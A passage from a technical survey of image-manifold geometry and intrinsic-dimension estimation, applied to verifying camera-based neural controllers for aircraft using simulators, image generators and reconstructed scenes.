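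The methods can work well with enough samples and a simple scene. Donoho and Grimes gave Isomap 100 images, each 64 pixels square, of a disk at random positions. It recovered the layout of the positions almost perfectly, with noticeable errors mainly where samples were sparse. Donoho and Grimes also explain why the infinite path lengths don't prevent this. Blurring the images slightly, as happens when they are recorded as pixels, makes every path length finite. A blur of width h multiplies all the lengths by about the same factor, proportional to 1/√h, which cancels when one length is compared with another.

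They prove that path lengths then match distances between parameters for several kinds of change, including a horizon that changes shape and a cartoon face whose eyebrows and lips move. The match fails for a rectangle that changes in height and width, because widening a tall rectangle alters more pixels than widening a short one. It also fails when objects hide each other, and for many perspective views of three-dimensional scenes. These failures are more relevant to an aircraft, because as it flies over a town, its camera records buildings in perspective that change size in the image and hide one another.

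### Loops, crossings and corners

If nothing else changes, a drone that hovers and turns through 360 degrees ends with the image it started with. Its images form a closed loop, which no single coordinate can label without a break, since headings of 359 degrees and 1 degree are neighbours. A loop is still a manifold, and two overlapping sets of labels are enough to describe it, but finding the loop from samples is harder. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) constructs a loop of 64 × 64 images by moving a soft bump around a circle. It notes that training images lie further apart in pixel space than in the compressed representations that many image generators use, so many different manifolds can pass through the same samples.

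The set can also cross itself. A drone that passes over two identical patches of snow on one flight records the same image twice, with different images before and after each. Several branches of the curve of images meet at that point, so no neighbourhood of it looks like a line. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that "manifold hypothesis" is the wrong name for the assumption that data have few dimensions, because a manifold must have the same dimension everywhere and cannot branch. Three lines that meet in a Y are one-dimensional but are not a manifold. A manifold can also have many dimensions, as a 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space does.

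Occlusion, where one surface hides another, adds corners to the set of images. Wakin and colleagues rendered a cube face-on and turned it slightly about each of three axes. Rolling the cube clockwise and anticlockwise changed the image in opposite ways, as it would on a smooth surface. Tilting it forwards and backwards revealed different side faces, so those two changes were not opposites, and neither were the changes from turning it left and right. The set therefore had five separate directions at that point instead of three. It had four when two faces were visible and three when three were visible.

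These viewpoints are rare for a single cube, but a region contains many objects. A camera can see a wall only from one side of the plane the wall lies in, so the image set has a corner wherever the camera crosses that plane with the wall in its field of view. A village with hundreds of walls has hundreds of these planes.

Blurring the images does not remove the corners. Rhodin, Robertini and colleagues (2015) show in *A Versatile Scene Model with Differentiable Visibility Applied to Generative Pose Estimation* that a blurred image still changes abruptly when one object disappears completely behind another. They replace the solid objects in their model with translucent clouds, so that surfaces come into view gradually. This makes it easier to estimate a person's pose from video, but it smooths only the model of the scene, not the set of real photographs.

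### Repairing the geometry with blur

Wakin and colleagues dealt with moving edges by blurring the images to different degrees. *A geometric approach to multi-view compressive imaging* uses views of a teapot from different camera positions to illustrate that more blur makes the set smoother. Wakin and colleagues used this to find the parameters behind a given image. Their method starts with a guess at the parameters, renders the corresponding image, and heavily blurs both that image and the given one. It then uses the tangent plane of the blurred set to improve the guess, and repeats the process with less blur.

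In one test, the initial guess for a disk's position was off by about 39 pixels in one direction and 49 in the other. Four rounds reduced both errors to less than a thousandth of a pixel. With heavy noise added to the image, the final errors were still below a third of a pixel. In another test, on a noisy image of a 20-sided solid with six unknown parameters, the rotation errors fell from 50, 23 and 20 degrees to below one degree.

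These results show that a set without tangent planes can still be navigable. But the method renders a new image for every guess, so it needs a model of the object, and nobody has a complete model of a region. Nagaraj and colleagues object that the procedure cannot work from a collection of photographs alone, and that blurring discards fine detail. That detail may be what matters in the aircraft-detection system described earlier, where a helicopter can occupy a single pixel. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of four pixels reduces the contrast of a one-pixel dot to about 1 per cent of the original, so a difference of 100 brightness levels becomes one level.

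### Measuring movement instead of brightness

Nagaraj and colleagues propose keeping the images sharp and changing how the distance between them is measured. Their measure uses optical flow, a field of arrows that shows where the content of each pixel in one image appears in another. If a disk moves 40 pixels, the arrows on it are 40 pixels long, whether or not the old and new positions overlap, so the distance is proportional to the movement. Moving the content halfway along the arrows gives one disk in an intermediate position, whereas averaging the images would give two faint disks.

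A test of this idea used patches of 200 × 200 pixels cropped from random positions in a larger image. Isomap recovered the positions almost perfectly from the optical-flow distances between patches, but did much worse with ordinary Euclidean distances.

Optical flow requires the two images to show the same content. Flow methods commonly assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves, which fails when snow falls or a cloud covers the sun. The flow arrows are also undefined where something has come into view or disappeared. Nagaraj and colleagues use consistency checks to discard unreliable arrows. For images with no direct flow between them, they add up the distances along a chain of intermediate images. To connect photographs of two different valleys, each image in the chain would have to share enough content with the next, which again requires dense sampling.

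Matching images by flow also does not reliably reveal unfamiliar objects. If a hot-air balloon appears in a view that is otherwise well represented in the data, nothing in the nearest stored image matches the balloon. But a wall that has just come into view from behind a roof has no match either, so a detector that treated every unmatched area as a warning would raise false alarms.

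## How many dimensions do image data have when measured?

Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension of an image set from a sample of photographs, without knowing the shape of the set. Most methods use the distances between neighbouring images. If points are scattered evenly over a sheet of paper, doubling the radius of a circle around one of them takes in about four times as many points, because area grows as the square of the radius. For points scattered through a room, doubling the radius of a sphere takes in eight times as many. In d dimensions, the number of points grows as the radius to the power d, so the rate of growth gives d. This still works if the sheet is bent, provided the circle is small compared with the bends.

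Elizaveta Levina and Peter Bickel turned the idea into a maximum likelihood estimator, which chooses the dimension that makes the observed distances most probable. For an image x, let T<sub>j</sub> be the Euclidean distance to its j-th nearest neighbour in the collection. The estimated dimension at x is

d(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) × (ln(T<sub>k</sub>/T<sub>1</sub>) + ln(T<sub>k</sub>/T<sub>2</sub>) + … + ln(T<sub>k</sub>/T<sub>k−1</sub>)) ]<sup>−1</sup>

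where k is the number of neighbours, which the user chooses. If images lie evenly around x, the average logarithm is about 1/d, and its reciprocal is the dimension. In two dimensions, the nearer neighbours are typically about 61 per cent as far away as the k-th one. In 40 dimensions the figure is 97.5 per cent, and in 80 it is 98.8 per cent, so large dimensions are hard to tell apart.

The formula assumes that the images are independent samples and that their density is constant within each neighbourhood. The second assumption is reasonable only if the neighbours are close, which they rarely are in high dimensions, because a small ball around an image contains so little of the set. With a million images from a six-dimensional set, the nearest neighbour is about a tenth of the set's width away. With 40 dimensions, it is about 70 per cent of the width away, and the neighbourhood covers much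 of the set.

### Estimates for photograph collections

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) applied the estimator to seven standard image collections, with k between 3 and 20. The estimates were 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST (handwritten digits), 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object), and 26 to 43 for ImageNet (over a million varied photographs), although each ImageNet image consisted of 150,528 numbers.

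Nobody knows the true dimension of these collections, so the researchers checked the method on artificial pictures. BigGAN, an image generator, turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture. They let ten of the numbers vary, fixed the others at zero and generated pictures of basenji dogs. This kind of generator cannot produce a set with more dimensions than it has varying inputs, so the set of pictures had at most ten dimensions. The estimates settled around ten as the number of pictures grew, though they settled lower for some other subjects, such as coffee.

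The same check worked less well with more inputs. For 10,000 dog pictures with 32 varying inputs, the estimates ranged from 16 to 28, depending on k. With 64 inputs they ranged from 20 to 32, and with all 128 they were almost the same. An estimate of 30 could therefore come from a set with many more dimensions, unless the extra inputs barely changed the pictures. ImageNet has about a hundred times as many images, but in 64 dimensions this only reduces the distance to the nearest neighbour from about 87 to 81 per cent of the set's width.

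In another test, Pope and colleagues added random variation in 2,560 independent directions to the CIFAR-10 photographs. The altered data must have at least 2,560 dimensions, but the estimates were between 136 and 197. They attribute the shortfall mainly to having too few images.

Their experiments on learning are more directly useful to someone collecting training data. They trained a network to tell generated basenjis from generated beagles. As the number of varying inputs to the image generator rose from 16 to 128, the network needed more training pictures to reach the same error rate. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference. Real collections with higher measured dimension also tended to need more training pictures.

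This suggests that how much data is needed depends on how the images vary and hardly at all on the number of pixels. But the enlargement only copied existing pixels, while a sharper camera on an aircraft would also record new details, which could add dimensions.

### Different estimators, different answers

Pope and colleagues also tried three other estimators on CIFAR-10. The maximum likelihood method gave 21 dimensions, and the others gave 7, 11 and 96.

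*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) compared eight methods more systematically. One test used 698 images of a sculpted face. Two numbers describe the camera's position and one describes the lighting, so the set should have three dimensions. Another test used 6,742 handwritten images of the digit 1, which researchers believe to have between 8 and 11 dimensions. The table shows the results for five of the methods.

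| Method | What it uses | Faces | Digit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | Distances to the two nearest neighbours | 3.5 | 13.0 |
| Maximum likelihood | Distances to k nearest neighbours | 4.3 | 9.0 |
| Wasserstein | How fast random samples grow alike as they get larger | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Local PCA | Flat patches fitted to neighbours | 10.1 | 15.4 |
| CA-PCA | Flat patches with a correction for curvature | 25.7 | 84.7 |

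CA-PCA gave the worst estimates here but was among the best methods on artificial manifolds. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux suspect that in a space with thousands of axes, many small variations add up and look like extra dimensions. Moving edges may also contribute, since flat patches fit them only over very small movements. The expected dimension for the digits is uncertain because it comes from earlier estimates, while the three dimensions of the faces come from how the images were made.

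Estimating the dimension looks easier in theory than in practice. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux cite a result that, with the best possible method, the chance of getting the dimension wrong falls exponentially as the sample grows. But the result assumes noise-free samples from well-behaved manifolds with limited curvature, and photographs do not meet those conditions.

In *HomID*, Das, Iosue and Albert (2026) tested six estimators on manifolds of known dimension that bend more in some directions than in others. They kept the density of points even so that it could not cause errors. The estimators did worse on four of the five constructions than on earlier test sets. Because estimates also disagree on real data, Das and colleagues conclude that either the manifold hypothesis is wrong or the methods are biased.

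*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) tests the usual nearest-neighbour methods on manifolds of known dimension and shows that their underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises. This makes them unreliable even for comparisons, where a biased estimator could still be useful if it were always wrong by the same proportion.

They also give an argument that does not require knowing the true dimension. A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, and almost every common type of layer can stretch distances by only a limited factor, so it can lower the dimension of a set but cannot raise it. Yet researchers usually find that the estimated dimension rises through a network's early layers. If the later, higher estimate is right, the earlier one must be too low, so the estimates are not all wrong by the same proportion.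 This argument is about data inside networks, but people use the same estimators to rank photograph collections.

### How sensor noise raises the estimate

Noise in each pixel moves an image in a random direction, usually away from the set of noise-free images. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux added increasing amounts of noise to points on a five-dimensional sphere, and all eight dimension estimates rose. In their wider tests, larger noisy samples did not improve the estimates. Small neighbourhoods contain mostly noise, while large ones include the curvature of the manifold, so there may be no suitable size in between.

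In *3L-D*, Rueff, Ghezal and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with real cameras. They built scale models of countryside, forest, desert and city in a light-proof enclosure and repeated the same programmed movements at six light levels, from ordinary reference lighting to the equivalent of an overcast, moonless night. Corresponding frames lined up to within a pixel, so differences between them came from the lighting and the noise.

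Under reference lighting, the maximum likelihood method gave about 2.2 dimensions and TwoNN gave 3.1. The estimates rose to about 7 at the second night level, 20 at the third and between 31 and 36 at the fifth. By then most of the scene had disappeared, and the correlation between a frame and its well-lit counterpart had fallen to 0.23. These last estimates are within the range for ImageNet, so an estimate of 35 could come from varied photographs or from a few scenes obscured by noise. It is also far below the dimension of the noise itself, which can vary separately in every pixel.

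The low estimates in good light are also a misleading measure of variety. The frames of one film lie along a curve with time as its only parameter, and a frame's nearest neighbours are mostly those just before and after it. An estimate from video of a single flight would likewise describe the flight path more than the region below. The estimates may be two or three instead of one because of remaining noise, or because of the square-root law for moving edges, under which one parameter can count as two.

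### Separate manifolds with different dimensions

A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but a collection of both simple and complicated pictures probably does not. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, propose that images lie on several separate manifolds, whose dimensions may differ. In handwriting, for example, an 8 probably takes more numbers to describe than a 1. Changing a 2 gradually into an 8 would also pass through shapes that are neither, which suggests that the two digits lie on separate manifolds.

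Many image generators are continuous functions whose possible inputs form a single connected region. Brown and colleagues prove that the outputs of such a function must also be connected, so a generator trained on separate classes will also produce some images in the gaps between them. They used this limitation to test whether the classes are separate. If they are, one generator per class should do better than a single generator, even with the same total amount of computation.

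Lower scores mean better image quality. On handwritten digits, using a separate generator for each class instead of a single generator reduced the score from 19.1 to 13.5. Dividing the digits at random raised it to 23.7, so the improvement did not come simply from having more generators. The evidence from other collections was less clear. For photographs of house numbers, the random division scored better than the division by class. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the single generator scored better, perhaps because each class had too few images.

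They then estimated the dimension of each class and found that it varied widely within every collection except the house numbers. These estimates have the weaknesses of the maximum likelihood method, although the range was similar for different values of k.

Images of a single region are less likely than those in CIFAR-10 to form separate pieces. CIFAR-10 has gaps because people assembled it from ten kinds of object, whereas an aircraft's camera images can change continuously as it flies from a forest to a lake. Rueff and colleagues found no evidence of separate manifolds in their scale-model scenes. Differences in dimension are more relevant to an aircraft camera, since a tile showing a village can vary in many more ways than a tile of clear sky.

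### A Klein bottle in tiny patches

Researchers have identified a shape in data from very small images. *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images* (Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues, 2008) studied high-contrast patches of 3 × 3 pixels. According to *Move Schedules* (2021), the patches came from about 4,000 black-and-white photographs that Hans van Hateren took around Groningen in the Netherlands. Each patch has nine pixel values. Subtracting its average brightness and scaling its contrast to a standard value removes two dimensions, so each patch becomes a point on a seven-dimensional sphere.

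The patches are unevenly distributed over this sphere. Carlsson and colleagues found that the densest region follows a two-dimensional surface with the topology of a Klein bottle, a closed surface that cannot fit into three-dimensional space without passing through itself.

A patch's position on this surface depends on two numbers, the first of which is the angle of its striped pattern. The second describes the brightness profile across the stripes, which can change gradually from an edge (dark to light) to a line (dark, light, dark), then to the reversed edge, the reversed line and back to the start. Rotating the pattern by 180 degrees reverses an edge but leaves a line unchanged. This difference gives the surface its twist. Without the twist, the surface would be a torus, like the outside of a ring doughnut.

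They used persistent homology to check the shape against data. This method connects points that are closer than a chosen distance and records which loops and cavities remain as the distance increases. Features that last are likely to belong to the underlying shape, while short-lived ones usually come from the sampling. The result depends on the level of detail. *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* (2021) describes three shapes that appear in the same patches at different resolutions: a circle, three circles and the Klein bottle.

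According to *Move Schedules*, about 60 per cent of the high-contrast patches lie close to the Klein bottle, in a neighbourhood that takes up about 21 per cent of the sphere's volume. Patches are therefore nearly three times as dense there as they would be if they were spread evenly over the sphere. The rest are spread widely, and all the patches together take up about 84 per cent of the volume.

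Knowing the shape of the set of patches also does not give the shape of the set of whole images. A greyscale tile of 512 × 512 pixels has about 262,000 values and contains about 29,000 non-overlapping patches. Even if every patch lay exactly on the surface, each would need four numbers (angle, profile, brightness and contrast), or about 116,000 for the whole tile. Any further reduction has to come from how the patches fit together.

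Researchers have extended the approach to patches of optical flow. *An Extended Topological Model For High-Contrast Optical Flow* (2026) describes an earlier model in which these patches form a torus, with one circle of patches for each direction of camera motion.

### Estimating how common each image is

In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) give the most detailed evidence against image data having a single low dimension. They trained a neural network on ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 grey pixels, to estimate the probability density at any image in that format. Each image is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

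The network is trained on photographs with random noise added. It receives a noisy image and the noise level, and estimates the logarithm of the density. Training requires the slope of this estimate to lead back towards the clean photograph. Slopes alone would not fix the relative densities of separate clusters of images, so the training also checks how the density changes with the noise level. More noise makes the clusters merge, which allows the network to compare them. At the highest noise level the distribution is nearly Gaussian, and the known density of a Gaussian sets the overall scale.

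Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 photographs and found that both gave nearly the same density for each image. The two networks could still share a bias, and there is no proof that the method always finds the true density. The network's average score on photographs it had not seen was comparable to that of the best existing models.

The average log density gives an estimate of about 10<sup>5,180</sup> typical images at this size, out of about 10<sup>9,860</sup> possible arrays. Only about one in 10<sup>4,680</sup> possible arrays is therefore a typical image. But there are still as many typical images as there are pictures that can be made by choosing about 2,150 pixels freely and fixing the rest.

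The density also differs between photographs, by a factor of up to about 10<sup>14,000</sup> across the 50,000 test images. Images with a small object on a blank background had the highest densities, and those full of fine texture had the lowest. Changing the brightness had little effect on the density, but raising the contrast lowered it.

An image with such a low density can still appear in a collection because there are so many more images like it. Textured images occupy a much larger volume of pixel space, which nearly makes up for their lower density, just as a large rural area can have the same population as a far more crowded city. Simple statistical models of images predict that almost all typical images have nearly equal densities, but the measured densities differ widely. These large differences also make density awkward as a score for spotting unfamiliar inputs.

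### Measuring dimension by removing noise

Guth and colleagues use noise removal to estimate the dimension around a single image. Suppose the only possible images are those from a camera sliding along a straight track past a motionless scene. Someone who knows all these images receives one with noise added and tries to recover the original. They can remove almost all the noise, because most of it produces pictures the camera could never take. They cannot remove the part that looks like a small movement along the track, because it produces another possible image. This leaves one direction of error, so the set has one dimension.

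Let x be the original image, t the variance of the noise added to each pixel, and y the noisy result. The best possible estimate of the original is E[x | y], the average of all the images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability. The effective dimension around x at noise level t is

d<sub>eff</sub>(x, t) = (1/t) × E[ ‖x − E[x | y]‖² ]

where the outer average is over different samples of noise. The noise adds a total squared error of about 4,096 × t to a 64 × 64 image. If the best estimate reduces this to 6 × t, the effective dimension is six.

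The measured dimension depends on the amount of noise, which sets the scale of the neighbourhood. A ribbon looks two-dimensional from close up, one-dimensional from further away and like a point from a great distance. The dimension can also increase with scale. A thread wound into a ball is one-dimensional up close but looks three-dimensional at the scale of the ball.

Guth and colleagues found nearly every possible dimension among the ImageNet photographs, from close to zero to nearly 4,096, over a wide range of noise levels. Simple images with high probability density had low-dimensional neighbourhoods even at fairly small scales. Heavily textured images had neighbourhoods with nearly the full number of dimensions even at fairly large scales, because almost any small change gave another plausible texture.

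These figures are less reliable at very small scales. With brightness measured from 0 to 1, the noise variance ranges from 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup>. The images have only 256 grey levels, and Guth and colleagues warn that this limits the resolution to a variance of about 10<sup>−5</sup>, where the noise is roughly one grey level. The network was not trained below 10<sup>−9</sup>, and its design makes every neighbourhood full-dimensional at small enough scales. But at the upper end of the range the noise is about 26 grey levels, so rounding cannot explain all the high dimensions.

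Differences of scale may also explain part of the gap between thousands of dimensions and the 26 to 43 that Pope and colleagues found for ImageNet. Nearest-neighbour methods can only use the distances between photographs in the collection, which are large. The effective dimension falls as the noise level rises, eventually reaching zero. The two methods are not equivalent, but their results are consistent with photographs differing in relatively few major ways and many minor ones.

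### Which manifold claim survives

These findings show that realistic images do not lie exactly on one smooth manifold with a fixed, low dimension. Sensor noise moves images off any such manifold, and the number of ways an image can vary depends on its content and on the scale of the changes. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* adopts the looser view that images lie near a manifold. It argues that its theorems for exact manifolds still describe such data when the added noise is much larger than the data's "thickness" around the manifold.

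The looser version describes simple images and coarse differences reasonably well, but it describes fine texture poorly. It also does not fully explain why neural networks can learn from a practical number of photographs. Guth and colleagues conclude that the dimensions they measured are still too high to explain this, so images must have further regularities that nobody has yet described.

The evidence that image data lie in separate pieces is also mixed. Guth and colleagues found that any two photographs are connected by a path of high-density images, which fades one photograph to uniform grey and then brings up the other. By that standard ImageNet is not in separate pieces, although there may be gaps among images with normal contrast. Fog also fades a real view towards grey, so whether the images of a region form separate pieces depends partly on the weather that the operating conditions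 allow.

With fixed camera settings, the noise-free images of a single frozen region have at most six dimensions, one for each parameter of the camera's pose. This limit does not depend on any estimator, but the measured dimension can be much higher. A drone crossing 10 kilometres of meadow records one unrelated arrangement of grass after another, so the six-dimensional set of images is folded like thread wound into a ball. A realistic sample of these images could look as if it had hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

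### Measurements of aerial and satellite data

Models that describe places on Earth may provide an example of this folding. Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations*, studied networks that turn a longitude and a latitude into a list of 256 to 512 numbers. Because an ordinary network of this kind has only two inputs, its lists can form a set of at most two dimensions. The estimated dimensions nevertheless ranged from about 2 to 10, presumably because the lists change so quickly from place to place that a sample doesn't reveal the smooth surface.

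Estimates of dimension also vary with terrain. *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (2026) examines AlphaEarth, which summarises satellite data about each place in 64 numbers. Across the mainland United States, the average estimate was 10.4 dimensions with 20 neighbours and 9.3 with 100. Estimates were highest along mountain fronts and boundaries between ecosystem types, and lowest on the Great Plains. Switzerland has a lot of mountain-front terrain, but these figures describe summaries of places, not camera images, so they do not transfer to an aircraft's camera.

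*DeepSat* (2015) estimated the dimension of small patches of aerial survey photographs of the United States from their pixels. It used DANCo, a method based on the distances and angles between neighbours. The average over ten random samples of 1,000 patches was 115 dimensions, compared with 16 for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10. The figure of 115 may be too high, because when Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux ran DANCo on real data with far more axes than dimensions, its estimates were often close to the number of axes. A high figure is still plausible, because grass and tree canopy are the kind of fine texture that has a high effective dimension.

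None of these measurements used images from one camera flown or driven repeatedly through a single region. A useful estimate for the Swiss aircraft-detection system would need images from many separate flights, because an estimate from consecutive frames would mostly reflect the flight path. Sky, forest and built-up areas would also need separate estimates, because an average over all three could be far too high for the sky and far too low for the forest.

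## Can a simulator or an image generator stand in for the set?

Engineers can produce some of the images of a region even if they cannot describe the whole set. A renderer computes the picture that a camera would take from a chosen position in a model of the world. An image generator learns from examples to make similar pictures. Both can substitute for the imaging map R and supply any number of images. With a renderer, the user knows the camera's pose and every object in the scene, so the images come with correct labels. A renderer can also show situations too dangerous to stage with a real aircraft.

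But a simulator, like any parametrisation, produces images without providing a way to test whether a given image belongs to the set, or whether the simulator can produce every image in the set. If nobody put hot-air balloons into the simulated scenery, generating more samples will never produce an image of one.

A simulator or image generator can miss images that the camera could record and produce images that the camera could not. The missing images are the more serious problem for a safety argument, because a proof about every image the substitute can produce does not cover them. Finding one real photograph that the substitute cannot reproduce proves that images are missing, but reproducing any number of photographs does not rule this out.

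### A world simple enough to describe exactly

The model in NNLander-VeriF has neither fault, as long as the world consists only of two runway edges. In Santa Cruz and Shoukry's test case, the aircraft's state determines every pixel of a 16 × 16 image. Membership can also be tested, because an array belongs to the set if its marked pixels are exactly those that the two edges would cross when seen from some permitted position.

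Santa Cruz and Shoukry wanted to prove properties of the path of an aircraft whose neural network turns each camera image into a change of pitch. Programs that verify neural networks can prove that a range of inputs leads only to a certain range of outputs. To use such programs on the camera as well, they rewrote it as a neural network, with weights calculated from geometry instead of learned from data. For each pixel, this network checks whether a runway edge crosses any of the pixel's four sides.

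Perspective made this difficult because it involves dividing by distance, and networks of this type can only compute functions made of flat pieces. Describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway appear in the image solved this, since the division then happens before the network runs. Joining the camera network to the control network then gave a single network that maps aircraft state to control action.

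Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the possible states into 4,096 small cubes. They calculated how far the control action could differ from its value at the centre of a cube without making the flight unsafe, and used a verification program to confirm that the network stayed within this limit. Each cube took 76 seconds on average, so checking all 4,096 would take about three and a half days.

The proof concerns one unsafe combination of distance, height and pitch, and covers 20 time steps of 0.1 seconds each. Besides the scenery, the model leaves out colour, shades of grey, roll and sensor noise, and the simulated aircraft flies at constant speed and always points towards the runway. More pixels would also make the proof much harder. The camera network needs 68 artificial neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or about 35,000 for the test images. A tile of 512 × 512 pixels would need about 36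 million, even if it showed only two lines.

A shadow across one of the edges would produce an array outside the set, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Runway images from Google Earth

Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025), in *LARD*, gave up this exactness to keep the scenery. Their software chooses aircraft poses along the approach to a runway and passes them to Google Earth Studio, an animation tool that renders views from satellite imagery. A person records the latitude, longitude and altitude of the runway's four corners once, and the software projects them into each picture with the same kind of geometry that NNLander-VeriF uses for runway edges.

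One manual annotation can therefore label any number of images. The original training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways, but Ducoffe and colleagues labelled only 103 frames from videos of real landings, because they had to label each one by hand.

The main task in LARD assumes clear daylight and a fully visible runway. Images from virtual globes such as Google Earth lack clouds and most night scenes, which is partly why Bougacha and colleagues kept to good weather. The ground imagery comes from photographs taken on particular days, so choosing a winter date in the software does not add snow. Ducoffe and colleagues warn that Google does not disclose how it combines and adapts the satellite images, and that this processing may introduce biases that real photographs do not have.

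Virtual globes also produce impossible images. While preparing LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues had to discard views from inside hillsides, runways with missing markings, and runways whose surface rose and fell every few tens of metres. These faults are easy to see, but subtler ones could remain.

Even the known parameters hold only within each simulated world. The same coordinates can mark slightly different places in different sources, and an error of a few metres at a runway corner makes a label useless. So Bougacha and colleagues placed a virtual camera above the end of each runway, found the painted stripes in the picture and calculated separate corner coordinates for every source.

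They then measured how much the choice of source matters. The sources were three virtual globes and two flight simulators, all rendering the same list of poses. They trained eleven runway detectors that had the same design and differed only in their training images. Five were trained on a single source each, five on all sources but one, and the last on all five. The test images showed airports absent from the training data.

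The detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from every other source. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps, which both drape flat satellite pictures over the terrain, worked reasonably well on each other's images but less well on sources with three-dimensional scenery. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score.

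Since the poses and airports were largely the same, these gaps come mostly from the rendering. A network can evidently learn features of a simulator that have little to do with runways. The detectors trained on four sources scored nearly as well as the one trained on all five, which is a good sign for transfer to a new source. But all the images show good weather, and the comparison did not include real footage, so the gap between simulators and a real camera could be larger than the gaps between simulators.

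### Proofs about what a generator can make

For scenes too complex to model exactly, *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes replacing the camera with a neural network trained to generate images.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used an image generator to stand in for the set of camera images from an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator makes images and a second network learns to tell them from the training images. Both improve during training, so the generator's images become harder to distinguish from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two further numbers that account for other variation in the images.

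As in NNLander-VeriF, joining the generator to the control network gives one network with only a few inputs. Katz and colleagues could then prove that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and steers it towards the centre. The proof covers every combination of inputs in the permitted range, and so every image the generator can make from them. It does not cover images that the camera can record but the generator cannot make, so Katz and colleagues also provide a recall metric, which estimates how well the generator captures the plausible images.

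*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) lists the simplifications that made the proof feasible. Katz and colleagues reduced the original colour images from 200 × 360 pixels (216,000 numbers) to 8 × 16 grey pixels (128 numbers), and replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitated it. Reducing the images this much removes most of the fine texture that gives photographs a high effective dimension, and could also remove a small obstacle on the runway.

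Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, state what a generator must achieve before such a proof applies to a real camera. Let h(s, ω) be the image that the camera records in state s under surrounding conditions ω, and let g(s, z) be the generator's image for the same state and additional inputs z. They assume that for every s and ω there is some z with

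‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε

If every image the camera can record lies within a distance ε of one the generator can make, then a proof that covers all the generated images and everything within ε of them also covers the camera's images.

They tested the assumption on images kept out of training, from three simulators and from a small racing car in a physical model city. For each image, they searched for the z that gave the closest match. The average error fell quickly as they increased the length of z from 2 numbers to 64. They note that the search may miss the best z, so the true match could be better than measured. But the assumption concerns the worst case, and a few images could have no good match even if the average error is low. The test images also came from the same simulators and model city as the training images, so they are unlikely to reveal conditions that the whole collection lacks.

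The final guarantee combines proof with sampling. Ma and colleagues draw 2,000 starting states at random and try to prove, for each one, that the vehicle stays safe for a given number of steps whatever the value of z. With 95 per cent confidence, the probability of safety for a new starting state is at least

(verified starting states / 2,000) − √( ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 2,000) )

The subtracted term is about 0.03, so the guaranteed probability cannot exceed 97 per cent even if every proof succeeds. The 5 per cent chance of error covers only bad luck in drawing the starting states, not the possibility that the assumption about the generator is false.

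### Scenes reconstructed from photographs

Engineers can also build a model of a real place from photographs. A radiance field is a function, usually a neural network, that gives the density of every point in a scene and its colour from every direction. Gaussian splatting instead represents the scene with soft coloured blobs, often hundreds of thousands of them. In both cases, software adjusts the model until its views match the photographs. The model can then render views from positions where nobody took a picture.

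In *Abstract Rendering*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) calculate upper and lower bounds on the pixel values across all views from a continuous range of camera poses. An ordinary splatting program works out where each blob appears in the image and how opaque it is at each pixel, then blends the blobs in order of distance. Their version takes a range of poses instead of an exact one and carries the bounds through every step. Blending is difficult because the order of the blobs may change within the range. If several blobs could each be in front, a simple calculation counts them all at full strength, so its upper bound on the pixel's brightness is impossibly high. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing the blobs in pairs instead of sorting them.

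The result is an upper and a lower limit for each colour channel of each pixel. If any pixel of an array falls outside its limits, the array cannot be a view of the model from those poses. An array within the limits is not necessarily such a view.

In practice the limits are loose. In one test, the camera could move by 0.5 units in each direction through an airport made of about 878,000 blobs. Calculating the limits for a 160 × 160 pixel image took 20 minutes. The average gap between the upper and lower colours was 0.64, on a scale where the difference between black and white is 1.73. Across views from randomly chosen poses in the same range, the average gap was only 0.07. The limits also let each pixel vary independently, so they include many arrays that look like noise.

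Dividing the range into smaller pieces tightens the limits but takes longer. In a scene with pine trees, going from 100 pieces to 200 reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to 82 minutes. If the units in the airport scene are metres, covering the 10-by-10-kilometre example at heights from 50 to 150 metres with a fixed camera orientation would take ten billion runs like the first one, or about 380,000 years on the same hardware.

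The limits also apply only to the model, which reconstructs a simulated airport. Even a perfect reconstruction of a real airport would show only how it looked when someone photographed it.

Learned world models are networks that predict the next camera images from earlier images and the vehicle's actions. They are more flexible because they can generate traffic or weather that was absent from the original recording. But, as with the taxiing generator, they can only be used to test a controller in situations they can produce. They also lack a fixed geometric scene, so it is harder to tell whether an unusual sequence could really happen.

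### Limiting the error instead of describing the images

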